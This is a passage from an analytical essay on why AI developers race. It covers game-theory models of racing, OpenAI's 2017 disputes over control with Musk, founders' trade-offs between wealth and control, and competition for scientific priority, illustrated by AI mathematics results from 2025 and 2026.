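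Even if all three beliefs are true, racing may still be the wrong choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume. Two actors get 3 each if both hold back and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, each actor does better by racing, whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1, because of the added dangers, and the payoff for racing alone to 3, because the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. With the revised payoffs, an actor gains nothing by racing if the other holds back.

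This weakens the case for racing less than it seems to. With the new payoffs, an actor loses nothing by racing if the other holds back, and gets 1 instead of 0 if the other races. An actor who sees any chance that the rival will race would therefore still race, unless doing so changes what the rival does. Suppose the rival has a 40% chance of racing if the actor holds back. Holding back is then worth 1.8 on average, and racing is worth 2.2 if the rival's chance stays the same. Racing is worse only if it raises that chance above 60%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend their numbers only as a ranking, so the exact threshold means little, but their case depends heavily on how strongly rivals react to each other.

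### Two formal versions of the fear

A developer may fear that a rival's AI will go wrong, or that it will work and the rival will misuse it. Two economic models each capture one of these fears.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled dislike of a rival's success in *Racing to the precipice* (2016). Each team in their model chooses how much care to take, and more care slows it down. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds AI safely, 0 if the winning AI causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival builds AI safely. The number *e*, called enmity, ranges from 0 to 1. At 0, a team does not mind who wins and has no reason to take less care. At 1, it regards a rival's safe success as no better than a disaster. At 0.5, it would rather win with a 40% chance of disaster (an expected payoff of 0.6) than see a rival win with no risk (a payoff of 0.5).

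Tan models the fear that a rival's AI will go wrong, which he calls "benevolent preemption". The winner takes the whole prize, and a catastrophe costs both developers the same amount. The gain from deploying AGI first, compared with letting the rival do so, is

*sV* − *I* + *D*(*s* − *r*)

where *V* is the value of the prize, *I* is the cost of deployment, and *D* is the cost of a catastrophe. The developer thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability *s* and its rival's with probability *r*. If it considers both equally safe, the last term is zero and the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the choice, because waiting would not protect the developer from it. If it considers itself safer, the last term is positive. Tan calls this term the "saviour premium."

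The premium grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the developers who fear AI most may have the strongest reason to hurry. The premium alone can also be enough to make a developer deploy first. Suppose deployment costs 10 and a developer puts its own chance of safety at 90%. If it thinks its rival is equally safe, it will deploy first only if the prize is worth more than about 11. If it puts the rival's chance at 70% and the loss from a catastrophe at more than 50, the premium exceeds 10, and it will deploy first even if the prize is worth nothing. Sharing the prize among developers, one of Tan's remedies for racing, would not reduce this premium.

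The result assumes that the rival will deploy if the developer waits. If the rival would wait too, there is no disaster to prevent and the premium disappears. Tan defends the assumption by modelling a race that has already begun. He contrasts his result with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of the choice before a race starts, in which cooperation can be stable when the danger outweighs the advantage of being first.

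Musk's complaint about DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world" expresses enmity, because he feared what DeepMind would do if it succeeded. Amodei's wish to get ahead of reckless developers is closer to Tan's premium. Altman's 2015 email could fit either description, because he did not explain what was wrong with Google.

### An illustration with two developers

The following figures are invented. Two developers are equally likely to build AGI first. Each thinks its own AGI would have a 10% risk of causing a disaster and its rival's a 30% risk. Racing adds 5 percentage points to the risk from the racer's own AGI. If only one of them races, its chance of being first rises from 50% to 70%. The table shows the calculation either developer would make.

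| Who races | Own chance of being first | Own risk | Rival's risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| This developer only | 70% | 15% | 30% | 19.5% |
| The rival only | 30% | 10% | 35% | 27.5% |
| Both | 50% | 15% | 35% | 25% |

If the rival holds back, racing seems to cut the total risk from 20% to 19.5%, because it makes the supposedly safer developer more likely to win. If the rival races, racing too seems to cut the risk from 27.5% to 25%. Each developer therefore races regardless of what it expects the other to do, and believes that it is making the world safer.

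Suppose both developers are in fact equally safe, each with a 10% risk of disaster. Their racing has then raised the risk from 10% to 15%. Even if one of them was right about the difference in safety, the risk has risen from 20% to 25%. This calculation doesn't involve money, so a tax on profits would not change it.

The decision depends on how much safer than its rival each developer thinks it is. With these figures, starting a race seems to reduce the risk only if the developer believes its rival is more than 17.5 points more dangerous. Joining a race the rival has already started requires a difference of only 7.5 points. Two developers that each believed the other was 10 points more dangerous would both hold back if they trusted each other to do the same, but either would race if it thought the other had started.

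### What could weaken the fear

Verified limits could stop the race in the illustration even if neither developer's opinion of the other improved. Both prefer the 20% risk under mutual restraint to the 25% risk if both race. But each sees a small gain in cheating and a large danger in being cheated. Quick detection would remove most of the temptation, because a cheater whose rival soon responds by racing faces a risk near 25% instead of 19.5%.

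Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore want an agreement to include ways to verify compliance and heavy penalties for breaking it. They mention economic sanctions but admit that there are few concrete proposals for enforcement strong enough for AGI. They also consider deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. This might provide more time, but it could escalate into war, and cheaper computing would eventually let developers do without the large data centres that are easy to target.

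Evidence about a rival's safety would bear directly on a developer's belief about how dangerous that rival is. If outside evaluators showed a developer that its rival was only 5 points more dangerous, the developer would have no reason to race on these figures, even if the rival did. This is one reason it matters that OpenAI and Anthropic failed to agree on testing each other's models. But honest testing could also confirm that a rival is careless, which would strengthen the motive to race. Information about rivals' capabilities may also do harm. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the danger rises as teams learn more about how capable the others are.

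A developer that fears what its rival would do with a working AGI needs either trust in the people in charge or limits on what any winner could do with the technology. No safety test would reassure that developer. In 2015, Altman proposed that five people, including himself and Musk, decide how to use the technology for the good of the world. Within two years, OpenAI's founders were fighting over who would have control.

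Even if companies trusted one another, the fear of China would remain. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to support an international framework for slowing development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that American laboratories and policymakers feared that slowing down alone would hand the lead to China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point to the Cold War as proof that hostile powers can cooperate on dangerous technology. Cooperation on AI would need inspections that both governments accept, and it would have to cover both Chinese and American developers.

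## The wish for power and control

Founders who distrust their rivals usually want to run the company that will beat them. Some want power because they like being in charge, while others want it to carry out a mission because they trust their own judgement. A founder may also seek control to keep it from someone else, and would be content if nobody held it.

These aims are hard to tell apart until control and money conflict. The table shows what each aim would lead a founder to do and, for comparison, what a founder who wants only money would do.

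| What the founder wants | Gives up money for control? | Signs a contract to hand over control later? | Accepts a company that no one person controls? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | No | Yes, for a good price | Yes, if it raises the value of the shares |
| Power as an end | Yes | No | No |
| Power for a mission | Yes, while nobody else seems fit to lead | Yes, if the successors share the mission | Only if it serves the mission |
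| To keep power from someone else | Yes, to keep that person out | Yes, if that person can't take over | Yes |

The contract is the most useful test, because a founder who wants to lead only through the early years loses little by signing it.

### The 2017 negotiations

In July 2017 Musk told Brockman that a nonprofit had been the right structure for OpenAI early on but might no longer be. Brockman and Sutskever agreed. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* contains much of what they and Altman wrote over the following months about who would control the new company.

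On 28 August Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison to OpenAI, sent him notes of a conversation with Brockman and Sutskever. The two could accept Musk having nearly full control at first if he spent five to ten hours a week on the company. But they insisted on an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI and that power would be shared out after two or three years. Musk replied seven minutes later that this was "very annoying" and that Zilis should encourage them to start their own company.

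The talks continued anyway, and on 4 September Brockman told Zilis that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50% to 60% of the equity. Zilis asked what the shares were for if the board held all the power. Brockman thought the answer would depend on when, if ever, the company moved to a traditional board. Until then, a majority stake would have brought Musk money more than power, which fits OpenAI's claim that he wanted a fortune to build a city on Mars.

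Under the board structure Musk set out on 13 September, he would appoint four directors, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats. Musk would "unequivocally have initial control of the company," but he expected this to change quickly as the board grew to 12 members and probably to 16. His appointees' share of the votes would fall from 57% to 33% with 12 members and to 25% with 16, which he called his "min comfort level."

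The email also contained a rule that made this dilution uncertain. All but one of the existing directors would have to approve each new director. On a board of seven, any two directors could block a candidate, so Musk's four appointees could have kept their majority for as long as he wanted. Musk gave no date by which the board had to grow.

Sutskever and Brockman were close to committing when they changed their minds. On 20 September Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman, telling Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI." Musk had said that he did not want to control the final AGI and that he hated being a chief executive, yet he insisted on the title so that everyone would know who was in charge. Sutskever and Brockman shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship," and they thought it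 a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

They were also suspicious of Altman. "We don't understand why the CEO title is so important to you," they wrote, adding that his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals.

They also admitted that they had not pressed Musk on control because they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions.

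Musk answered nine minutes later that this was the "final straw." He said they could leave or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, but he would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. He also told Zilis that he had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever and needed ten days away to think.

According to OpenAI, Musk asked in October for two more board seats, a promise that Brockman and Sutskever would not quit for some time, and an agreement not to recruit one another's staff. They never agreed, and a few weeks later he began pressing them to merge OpenAI into Tesla, his car company.

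On 6 November Brockman wrote in his diary, about Musk, that "the true answer is that we want him out." He and Sutskever's first choice was a for-profit company with a suitable control structure, their second was a well-funded nonprofit, and their third was to quit and start something of their own. They preferred even the nonprofit to Tesla. But Brockman also wrote that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it without him. They did not remove Musk, and the diary records that Sutskever felt removing him would be morally wrong.

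Musk raised the idea of merging OpenAI with Tesla again in February 2018. Andrej Karpathy, a scientist who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, had suggested using Tesla's revenue to pay for AI research, because OpenAI could not otherwise match Google's spending. Musk forwarded the suggestion and called Tesla "the only path that could even hope to hold a candle to Google." Musk ran Tesla, so the merger would have given him the control he had failed to get in September. But he may also have believed Karpathy's argument that OpenAI needed Tesla's money. He left OpenAI's board that month.

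### What the founders said in court

Altman testified in May 2026 that Musk had at first suggested taking 90% of the equity. *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company* (Hairsine, 2026) quotes Altman as saying that the figure later softened but "always was a majority." According to Altman's testimony in Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so. KION reports that Altman, who had worked with many start-ups, doubted Musk would step back because leaders of successful companies rarely give up power.

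Altman also said that his co-founders had asked Musk what would happen to his control when he died. He recalled Musk answering that he hadn't thought about it much, but "maybe I should pass it to my children." Those words describe an idea Musk had barely considered, though Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* claimed that he wanted his children to inherit control. Altman was also Musk's opponent in a lawsuit, recalling a conversation from almost nine years earlier. Still, the answer suggests that Musk had no firm plan to share out power.

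Musk said his stake in OpenAI would shrink as new investors joined. In *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* (Ortutay, 2026), he compares it to his holding in Tesla, which began as a majority and is now about 15%. The comparison is fair for the shares, but Musk still runs Tesla with the smaller stake.

Musk also accused his co-founders of going back on what they had agreed. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) quotes him as saying that they really wanted a for-profit company with "as much shareholder ownership as possible" for themselves. The September email supports his complaint that they changed their minds late, but it counts against his explanation of why. In it, Sutskever and Brockman offered to give up their equity and make themselves easy to fire if working with him required it.

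Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that Sutskever testified Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me." Brockman described a 2017 meeting where Musk stormed out after the others refused him absolute control. "I actually thought he was going to hit me," Brockman said, according to TechCentral.ie's *Musk was going to hit me, OpenAI executive says at trial* (2026).

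OpenAI chose to publish some of the 2017 documents, including the messages about Musk's 50% to 60% stake and his email about the board, which both help its case. Zilis's August notes and the "AGI dictatorship" email in the archive come from the court record, and that email embarrasses Altman as well as Musk. California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* reports that Musk's lawyer used it at the trial to suggest that Altman had a "fixation" with being chief executive. OpenAI also published the diary's line about wanting Musk out, in reply to a passage of Musk's filing that did not quote it. The line is fairly reliable because it embarrasses OpenAI.

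Altman's testimony about the contract, if right, is the best evidence that Musk wanted power for its own sake. But someone who trusted only his own judgement about AGI might also refuse to sign. There is also an ordinary commercial explanation, since people who put up most of the money for a company usually expect to control it. Altman agreed that Musk was proposing to put in a lot.

Sutskever and Brockman offered to give up their own control, which fits a wish to deny control to any one person. Altman's motives are less clear. Sutskever and Brockman credited him with holding firm on the long-term control of AGI when they were ready to ignore the issue, but they could not work out why he wanted the top job so badly.

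### Founders who choose between wealth and control

Many founders face a milder version of this choice. Building a valuable company takes money and skilled people, and investors and senior staff ask for a share of control in return. Noam Wasserman, in *The founder's dilemma*, called this a choice between being "rich" and "king."

Wasserman (2017), in *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, measured the cost of founders keeping control in 6,130 American technology and life-science start-ups, using surveys from 2005 to 2012. He gave each company one point if a founder was still chief executive and one point if founders and other insiders held most of the board seats. About half of the companies answered the survey more than once, so he could compare the same company before and after its founders gave up some control.

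Companies whose founders had given up one level of control were valued 17% higher in this comparison, and 22% higher in a broader one that used every response. Wasserman reports these figures as the loss from keeping control, but his estimates imply a loss of about 15% to 18% when measured against the higher valuation. Companies with one more level of founder control had also raised about 26% to 34% less capital.

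These are associations, and the cause could run either way. Founders may keep control because their company is too weak to attract investors who would demand control. Wasserman's comparisons account for differences between companies that stay fixed over time, but not for changes in a company's prospects.

The study supports the idea that wealth and control often conflict, but it is a poor guide to how large the conflict is at an AI developer. The median company in the sample had 26 employees and had raised $7 million. The effect was no larger in industries that need a lot of capital, and that finding gives no reason to expect a larger effect in AI. The effect was also too small to detect in companies up to two years old, and OpenAI was 21 months old when the negotiations collapsed.

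Some founders get both control and money. In Wasserman's data, founders who had started a company before kept more control and also had more valuable companies, probably because investors competed to back them. Anthropic's founders plan to keep their majority of the votes while selling shares to the public. If investors accept this at little or no discount, the founders' control doesn't show how much money they would give up to keep it.

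A profit tax could make it cheaper for a founder to keep control. Suppose a founder owns 10% of a company that would be worth $100 billion under shared control but $82 billion under the founder's control. Keeping control costs the founder $1.8 billion. If a tax halved the company's value in both cases, the cost would fall to $0.9 billion.

### How fights over control create competitors

Founders can divide a company's shares among themselves, but only one person can have the final say. In AI, someone who loses a dispute over control can often leave, take colleagues along and raise money for a new company. The new company has to catch up quickly to attract staff and customers, and the old one faces another rival. A wish for control can therefore intensify the race even if nobody involved wanted to go faster.

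OpenAI's founders foresaw in 2017 that one of them might leave and start a competitor. Musk proposed a ban on recruiting one another's staff, which would have made this harder. Brockman wrote in his diary that he was unsure things would "end in a good place" if Musk started a competitor. When Musk left, he said he would build AGI at Tesla.

The later companies Anthropic, Musk's xAI and Safe Superintelligence also have founders who left OpenAI. Sutskever left in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which set out to build a safe superintelligent system before selling any products.

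Concern about safety helps explain why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, but they could have taken that concern to a university or to Google DeepMind. Starting a company gave them the final say and a larger financial stake than most employers would have offered. Seven people share the founders' controlling votes, which is more consistent with a wish to protect a mission than with one person's desire to rule. Most likely, the disagreement over safety was real and the founders sought control so they could act on it.

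The connection between the 2017 dispute and xAI is looser. Musk founded xAI five years after leaving OpenAI's board, when OpenAI had become far more valuable. In October 2022 he complained to Altman about OpenAI's $20 billion valuation, called it a "bait and switch," and pointed out that he had provided most of the early funding. That sounds more like anger about money and broken promises than about control. Altman attributed xAI to jealousy. But in February 2025 a group led by xAI offered to buy OpenAI's nonprofit, in a bid that Bloomberg put at $97 billion. Musk already had an AI company, so the bid suggests that he still wanted control of OpenAI, though OpenAI thought he was trying to slow down a competitor.

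Sutskever's departure followed a struggle over who should run OpenAI, but he doesn't seem to have wanted the job himself. He testified that he had worried about Altman's leadership for about a year before the board removed Altman in November 2023, a decision that a staff revolt reversed within days. He had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" in a memo to the board, and in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* he says he thought the appropriate action was "termination." Distrust explains his actions better than ambition does, and it is consistent with his position in 2017. He may then have started a company with no products because he had a different idea of how to do the research.

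Money is a weaker explanation in his case, because he was already going to be very rich if OpenAI succeeded. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that his OpenAI stake was worth about $5 billion in November 2025.

In all three cases, someone left because of a dispute about whether the leaders deserved to be in charge. But Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and DeepSeek have other origins, and investors' enthusiasm for AI would probably have led to more start-ups even if OpenAI's founders had got along. The disputes determined who led some of the new companies and perhaps how early they began.

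Rivals can also combine. Sutskever confirmed at the trial that OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a merger in 2023. It would have undone the most important of the splits, but the two companies would have had to agree on who would be in charge.

A founder who leaves over a dispute about control still needs investors to fund the next company. A profit tax would not resolve the dispute, but it might make the new company harder to finance.

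### Executives of large listed companies

The people in these stories are founders, but most executives are not. The head of a large listed company answers to shareholders and may want control of AI only because losing it would cost the company money.

Microsoft, which financed much of OpenAI's growth, fits this description well. In 2022 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, was alarmed that the company would lose $4 billion on the partnership the next year. He wrote that it made "no sense" to spend so much and "not have control of destiny," according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Nadella was asking for technical knowledge that would make Microsoft less dependent on OpenAI, as any careful buyer might. He also feared that Microsoft would become "the next IBM," a once-dominant company overtaken by others. JBizNews' *Altman Concludes Testimony in Musk Trial,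 Denies Nonprofit Promises* reports that an internal memo from January 2023 projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion.

A tax that took a large part of that return would have given Microsoft less reason to invest. Nadella might have continued some of the spending because he feared decline, but shareholders could have objected if it was no longer profitable.

Where founders hold most of the votes, other shareholders have much less power. Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at SpaceX can keep spending on AI after other owners would have stopped. Knowing that a company is listed on a stock exchange therefore doesn't help much in predicting how it would respond to a profit tax, unless its shareholders can also replace the person in charge.

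## Scientific prestige and the race for priority

Many people at frontier developers trained as scientists, and scientists compete for credit as well as for money and control. Credit for a discovery, which scientists call priority, normally goes to whoever makes it first. Wanting priority can make people hurry even when nobody expects to earn money from the result.

### Why the first discoverer gets the credit

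In 1957 the sociologist Robert K. Merton tried to explain why scientists quarrel so bitterly over who made a discovery first. Once a scientist publishes a discovery, anyone may use it, and the discoverer still owns only the recognition for having found it. Newton and Leibniz were defending that recognition when they fought over calculus.

The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David argued in 1994 that giving credit to whoever publishes first has practical advantages. Funders can't easily see how hard a scientist works, but they can see who published first. A second discovery of the same fact adds little, so funders have little reason to pay for it. And because credit comes only with publication, scientists have a reason to share findings they might otherwise keep secret. Dasgupta and David also warned that the competition could encourage bad behaviour, such as withholding data from rivals.

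The priority rule makes scientists hurry more when the runner-up gets less credit. If both teams shared the credit equally, neither would need to be first.

### What coming second costs

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured the difference in rewards between publishing first and second in structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Each protein has one correct structure, so a second paper on it mostly confirms the first. Journals require researchers to upload each structure to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it confidential until about the time of publication, usually two to six months later.

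If two teams upload structures of the same protein before either structure becomes public, both have finished without seeing the other's work. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects. They counted the team whose structure was made public first as the winner.

Losing papers received 21% fewer citations than winning ones and were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, but they still received 44% of each pair's citations. Hill and Stein checked whether better teams tended to win, which would exaggerate the penalty for losing, and found that a team's experience and standing did little to predict who would win.

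Scientists expect a much larger penalty for losing. The 822 structural biologists Hill and Stein surveyed thought, on average, that the loser would get 59% fewer citations than the winner. They also put the chance of a rival beating them between submission and publication at 27%, when it was about 3%.

Reputation also affects how readers divide the credit. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one received 65% of the citations, while an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46%, less than the laboratory it beat. A laboratory that wants credit for future discoveries therefore has good reason to become famous early.

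### Why scientists stop checking early

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, asked what this competition does to the work. In their model, a scientist chooses how long to spend on a project. More time makes the result better but gives an unseen rival more time to publish first. The scientist picks the time *m* that maximises

*e*^(−*rm*) × *P* × *Q*(*m*) × [*πa* + (1 − *π*)*b*]

where *P* is the importance of the question, *Q*(*m*) is the quality of the work after time *m*, and *r* is the rate at which the scientist discounts later rewards. The bracket is the expected share of credit: *a* for finishing first, *b* for finishing second, and *π* for the chance of finishing first. The scientist does not know when the rival started and has to guess.

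Importance multiplies the whole expression, so it encourages hurrying only indirectly, by attracting more rivals and lowering the chance that a slow worker will win. The model therefore predicts that scientists will rush their most important work the most.

As a simpler calculation, suppose a scientist would certainly be first by publishing today, but another month of checks would make the paper worth 10% more. The table shows how high the risk of losing the race during that month can be before the scientist does better to publish today.

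| What a losing paper gets, compared with the winner | Risk above which it pays to skip the checks |
|---|---|
| 79% of the citations (measured) | 43% |
| 41% of the citations (what scientists expect) | 15% |
| Nothing | 9% |

At a 30% risk, a scientist who judged the penalty correctly would keep checking, while one who held the survey's average belief would publish at once. A profit tax would not change these thresholds, because the reward is credit.

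The archive's data fit the prediction. Hill and Stein used what researchers would have known about a protein beforehand to estimate how many citations its structure would attract. They compared proteins near the top of these estimates with proteins near the bottom. The more promising proteins were 60% more likely to be the subject of a race. Teams finished their structures more than two months sooner, and those structures scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower on measures such as how sharply the experiment resolved the protein.

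Hill and Stein also tested whether quality fell for promising proteins because they are harder to solve. They looked at government-funded groups whose job was to map a wide range of proteins and who published only about a fifth of their structures in journals. If difficulty were the cause, these groups should have shown the same fall in quality, but theirs was smaller. In a separate experiment, Hill and Stein randomly varied how competitive a project appeared to researchers in several fields. Those who thought it very competitive worked faster and did fewer quality checks.

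Later teams recovered most of the lost quality by repeating the work, at about $120,000 per structure. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion. The damage from haste can be harder to repair in AI, because a developer that publishes a model's weights too early cannot recall them.

### How results bring in researchers and money

OpenAI's founders wanted impressive results partly because they needed to hire. In a December 2015 email in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Musk told Altman that the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract top talent. Two months later, he asked for a result within six to nine months that was significant enough for "key talent around the world to sit up and take notice."

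Sutskever replied that the team could produce a "conventionally significant result" in that time, but that changing the field would be harder, riskier and slower. The deadline, set to help recruitment, thus favoured the lesser result. At this stage he thought that AI lacked key ideas, that top people produced such ideas, and that large computing clusters mattered less.

By June 2017 he was telling Musk that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. His memo of 12 July, which called for an overwhelming hardware advantage, put "Have the best AI results each year" first among the things OpenAI had to do to build safe AGI. He also wanted to raise the number of graphics chips from 600 to 5,000 and to grow from 55 staff to 200 by January 2020. He expected OpenAI to need more money as its results improved.

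The memo shows that Sutskever saw annual victories as necessary, but it gives little evidence of whether he wanted the credit for its own sake. Good results would help OpenAI hire researchers and persuade someone to pay for the chips, and both would help it build AGI before Google did. An update he sent eight days later is more suggestive of pride, because it included information that would not have made OpenAI any faster. He reported that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms to produce a recent result and had said so explicitly in its technical papers.

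If the founders were right about hiring, a laboratory that produces a striking result can recruit better researchers, who then produce the next one sooner. To keep their staff, its rivals have to produce striking results too or raise pay. The emails show that OpenAI's leaders believed this, but they don't show how many people joined because of a particular result.

A profit tax would affect this cycle mainly through the chips, because investors who expected lower returns might pay for fewer of them. Talented researchers would still want to work where the discoveries were happening.

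### The 2025 mathematical olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for school students. On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's problems, enough for a gold medal. Former medallists hired by OpenAI had marked the answers. Two days later Google DeepMind announced the same score for its own model, whose answers the olympiad's graders had marked.

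Hassabis then wrote that Google DeepMind had waited because the organisers had asked AI companies not to announce results until independent experts had verified them and the students had enjoyed their success. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, answered that an organiser had asked OpenAI to wait only until the closing ceremony, and that it had done so. The companies may have received different requests, so the episode is weak evidence that OpenAI broke a promise. But two companies with identical scores argued in public over a gap of two days, and OpenAI had published without the official marking that Google DeepMind waited for.

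Neither company was selling the olympiad result. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's wins in that year's contests used a reasoning model it had not yet released. The wins may still have helped sell OpenAI's other products, since customers could take them as a sign of what was coming.

That October, OpenAI embarrassed itself by announcing a result too hastily. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Other people had already published the solutions the model found, and Weil deleted the post. OpenAI could have prevented the mistake by asking the mathematician who maintained the list of problems.

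### The rush for Navier–Stokes

A dispute in September 2026 matches Hill and Stein's model more closely, because both sides acted on guesses about what a rival had done. It concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For decades mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow could break down, its speed growing without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for the answer.

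OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the institute's prize problems, and they set the model to work on all the open ones. On 5 September, after 88 hours, a group of about 10,000 copies of the model working at once proved that such a flow can break down.

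The rumour turned out to concern Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with him privately. They had solved a related problem about frictionless fluids. OpenAI thought the pair had also solved Navier–Stokes, so it contacted them on 6 September and offered to publish at the same time and recognise their priority. The pair turned down its proposals.

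Buckmaster and Alpöge had wanted to spend weeks making their computer-generated proofs readable, but they published early with much rougher write-ups. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's announcement followed 12 hours later. Each side had hurried because of the other's work, even though they had solved different problems.

Altman said of OpenAI's decision to start, "We were curious if ours could do it too," according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). OpenAI's executives put the cost in the millions of dollars. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the output from all the problems attempted would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. OpenAI did not claim the $1 million prize, which would not have covered its costs.

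Curiosity is a believable motive, but spending a few million dollars was also a cheap way to advertise a model more capable than any OpenAI sold. Buckmaster alleged that an OpenAI researcher had wanted Alpöge's name removed because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. If that is true, the researcher wanted to keep credit from a competitor, possibly for commercial reasons or out of scientific rivalry. OpenAI's written account, however, credits both men.

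The episode is clear evidence that news of a rival's success can lead a developer to redirect its computing power within days. It's less clear that the episode made AI development as a whole faster or less careful. OpenAI ran very many copies of a model only days into training, but said it used the same monitoring and isolation as in all its tests of frontier models.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts and the 3-SAT result

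In early October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* that the release contains 377 mathematical results.

A mass release makes sense for anyone who wants priority. Once a developer's model can write hundreds of papers, a rival might publish first on any result the developer holds back for another month of checking. A mass release also makes sense as advertising. That August, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI had credited an earlier set of results to "our next major model."

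Mathematicians advising OpenAI had already objected to private companies using unreleased models to make breakthroughs. According to Pearl, OpenAI responded later in October that it did not seek academic credit for its internal models' discoveries, and it asked outside experts to lead the work of making them understandable to people. This is evidence against academic honours as a motive. But OpenAI still announced that its model had made the discoveries, which is the most useful kind of credit for a company that sells models.

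The announcement on 26 October included a result about 3-SAT, a problem that asks whether a set of true-or-false statements can satisfy a long list of simple conditions. The exponential time hypothesis, proposed in 1999, was that any method for solving 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with the number of statements. OpenAI's model disproved the hypothesis. The manuscript's title includes the date 25 October.

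Anthropic announced its own refutation on the same Monday, as AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports. The company added that its model had found the core algorithm on 16 October, a date that Voss (2026) repeats in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*. Publishing the date let Anthropic claim an earlier discovery even though OpenAI had already released its paper. Customers have little use for the date, so its publication is some of the better evidence that people at these companies care about priority.

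The algorithms themselves have no commercial value. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's method improves on trying every possibility only when the number of statements or conditions has more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such a problem. Voss gives a similarly impossible threshold for Anthropic's method.

The prestige could still be valuable. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public that same week (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #192*), and a famous result would help show investors what its unreleased models could do. Scientific pride and the share sale would both have been reasons to announce the result immediately.

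Both companies used Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, so speed did not put the refutation in doubt. It may have made other parts of the work less thorough. Szeider found that OpenAI's Lean proof covered a slower algorithm than the one in its main theorem, though still fast enough to refute the hypothesis. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic relied on AI models to confirm that its Lean proof matched its printed proof.

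Developers can also take their time. When Claude found a new result about the Riemann zeta function, copies of Claude searched 54 papers for earlier versions and proved the result again from scratch. Two Anthropic mathematicians then examined the work. Hill and Stein's model would predict this extra care if Anthropic saw no rival close behind, but a company worried about an embarrassing mistake would have done the same.

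Software can check a proof in hours, but no comparable tool can establish that a new model is safe. If developers hurry to release models for the same reasons they hurry to publish proofs, skipping checks will matter much more for the models.

### Demis Hassabis, a scientist inside Google

Demis Hassabis won the kind of credit that scientists compete for when he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold was trained on the Protein Data Bank, and it does by computation much of what the structural biologists Hill and Stein studied were racing to do by experiment.

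Google DeepMind gave away AlphaFold's predictions for about 200 million proteins, which a company interested only in immediate profit would have tried to sell. But Alphabet also founded a drug-discovery company, Isomorphic Labs, to build on the work, and Hassabis runs it as well as DeepMind. His scientific ambition has been commercially useful to Alphabet, which is probably one reason the company has paid for it.

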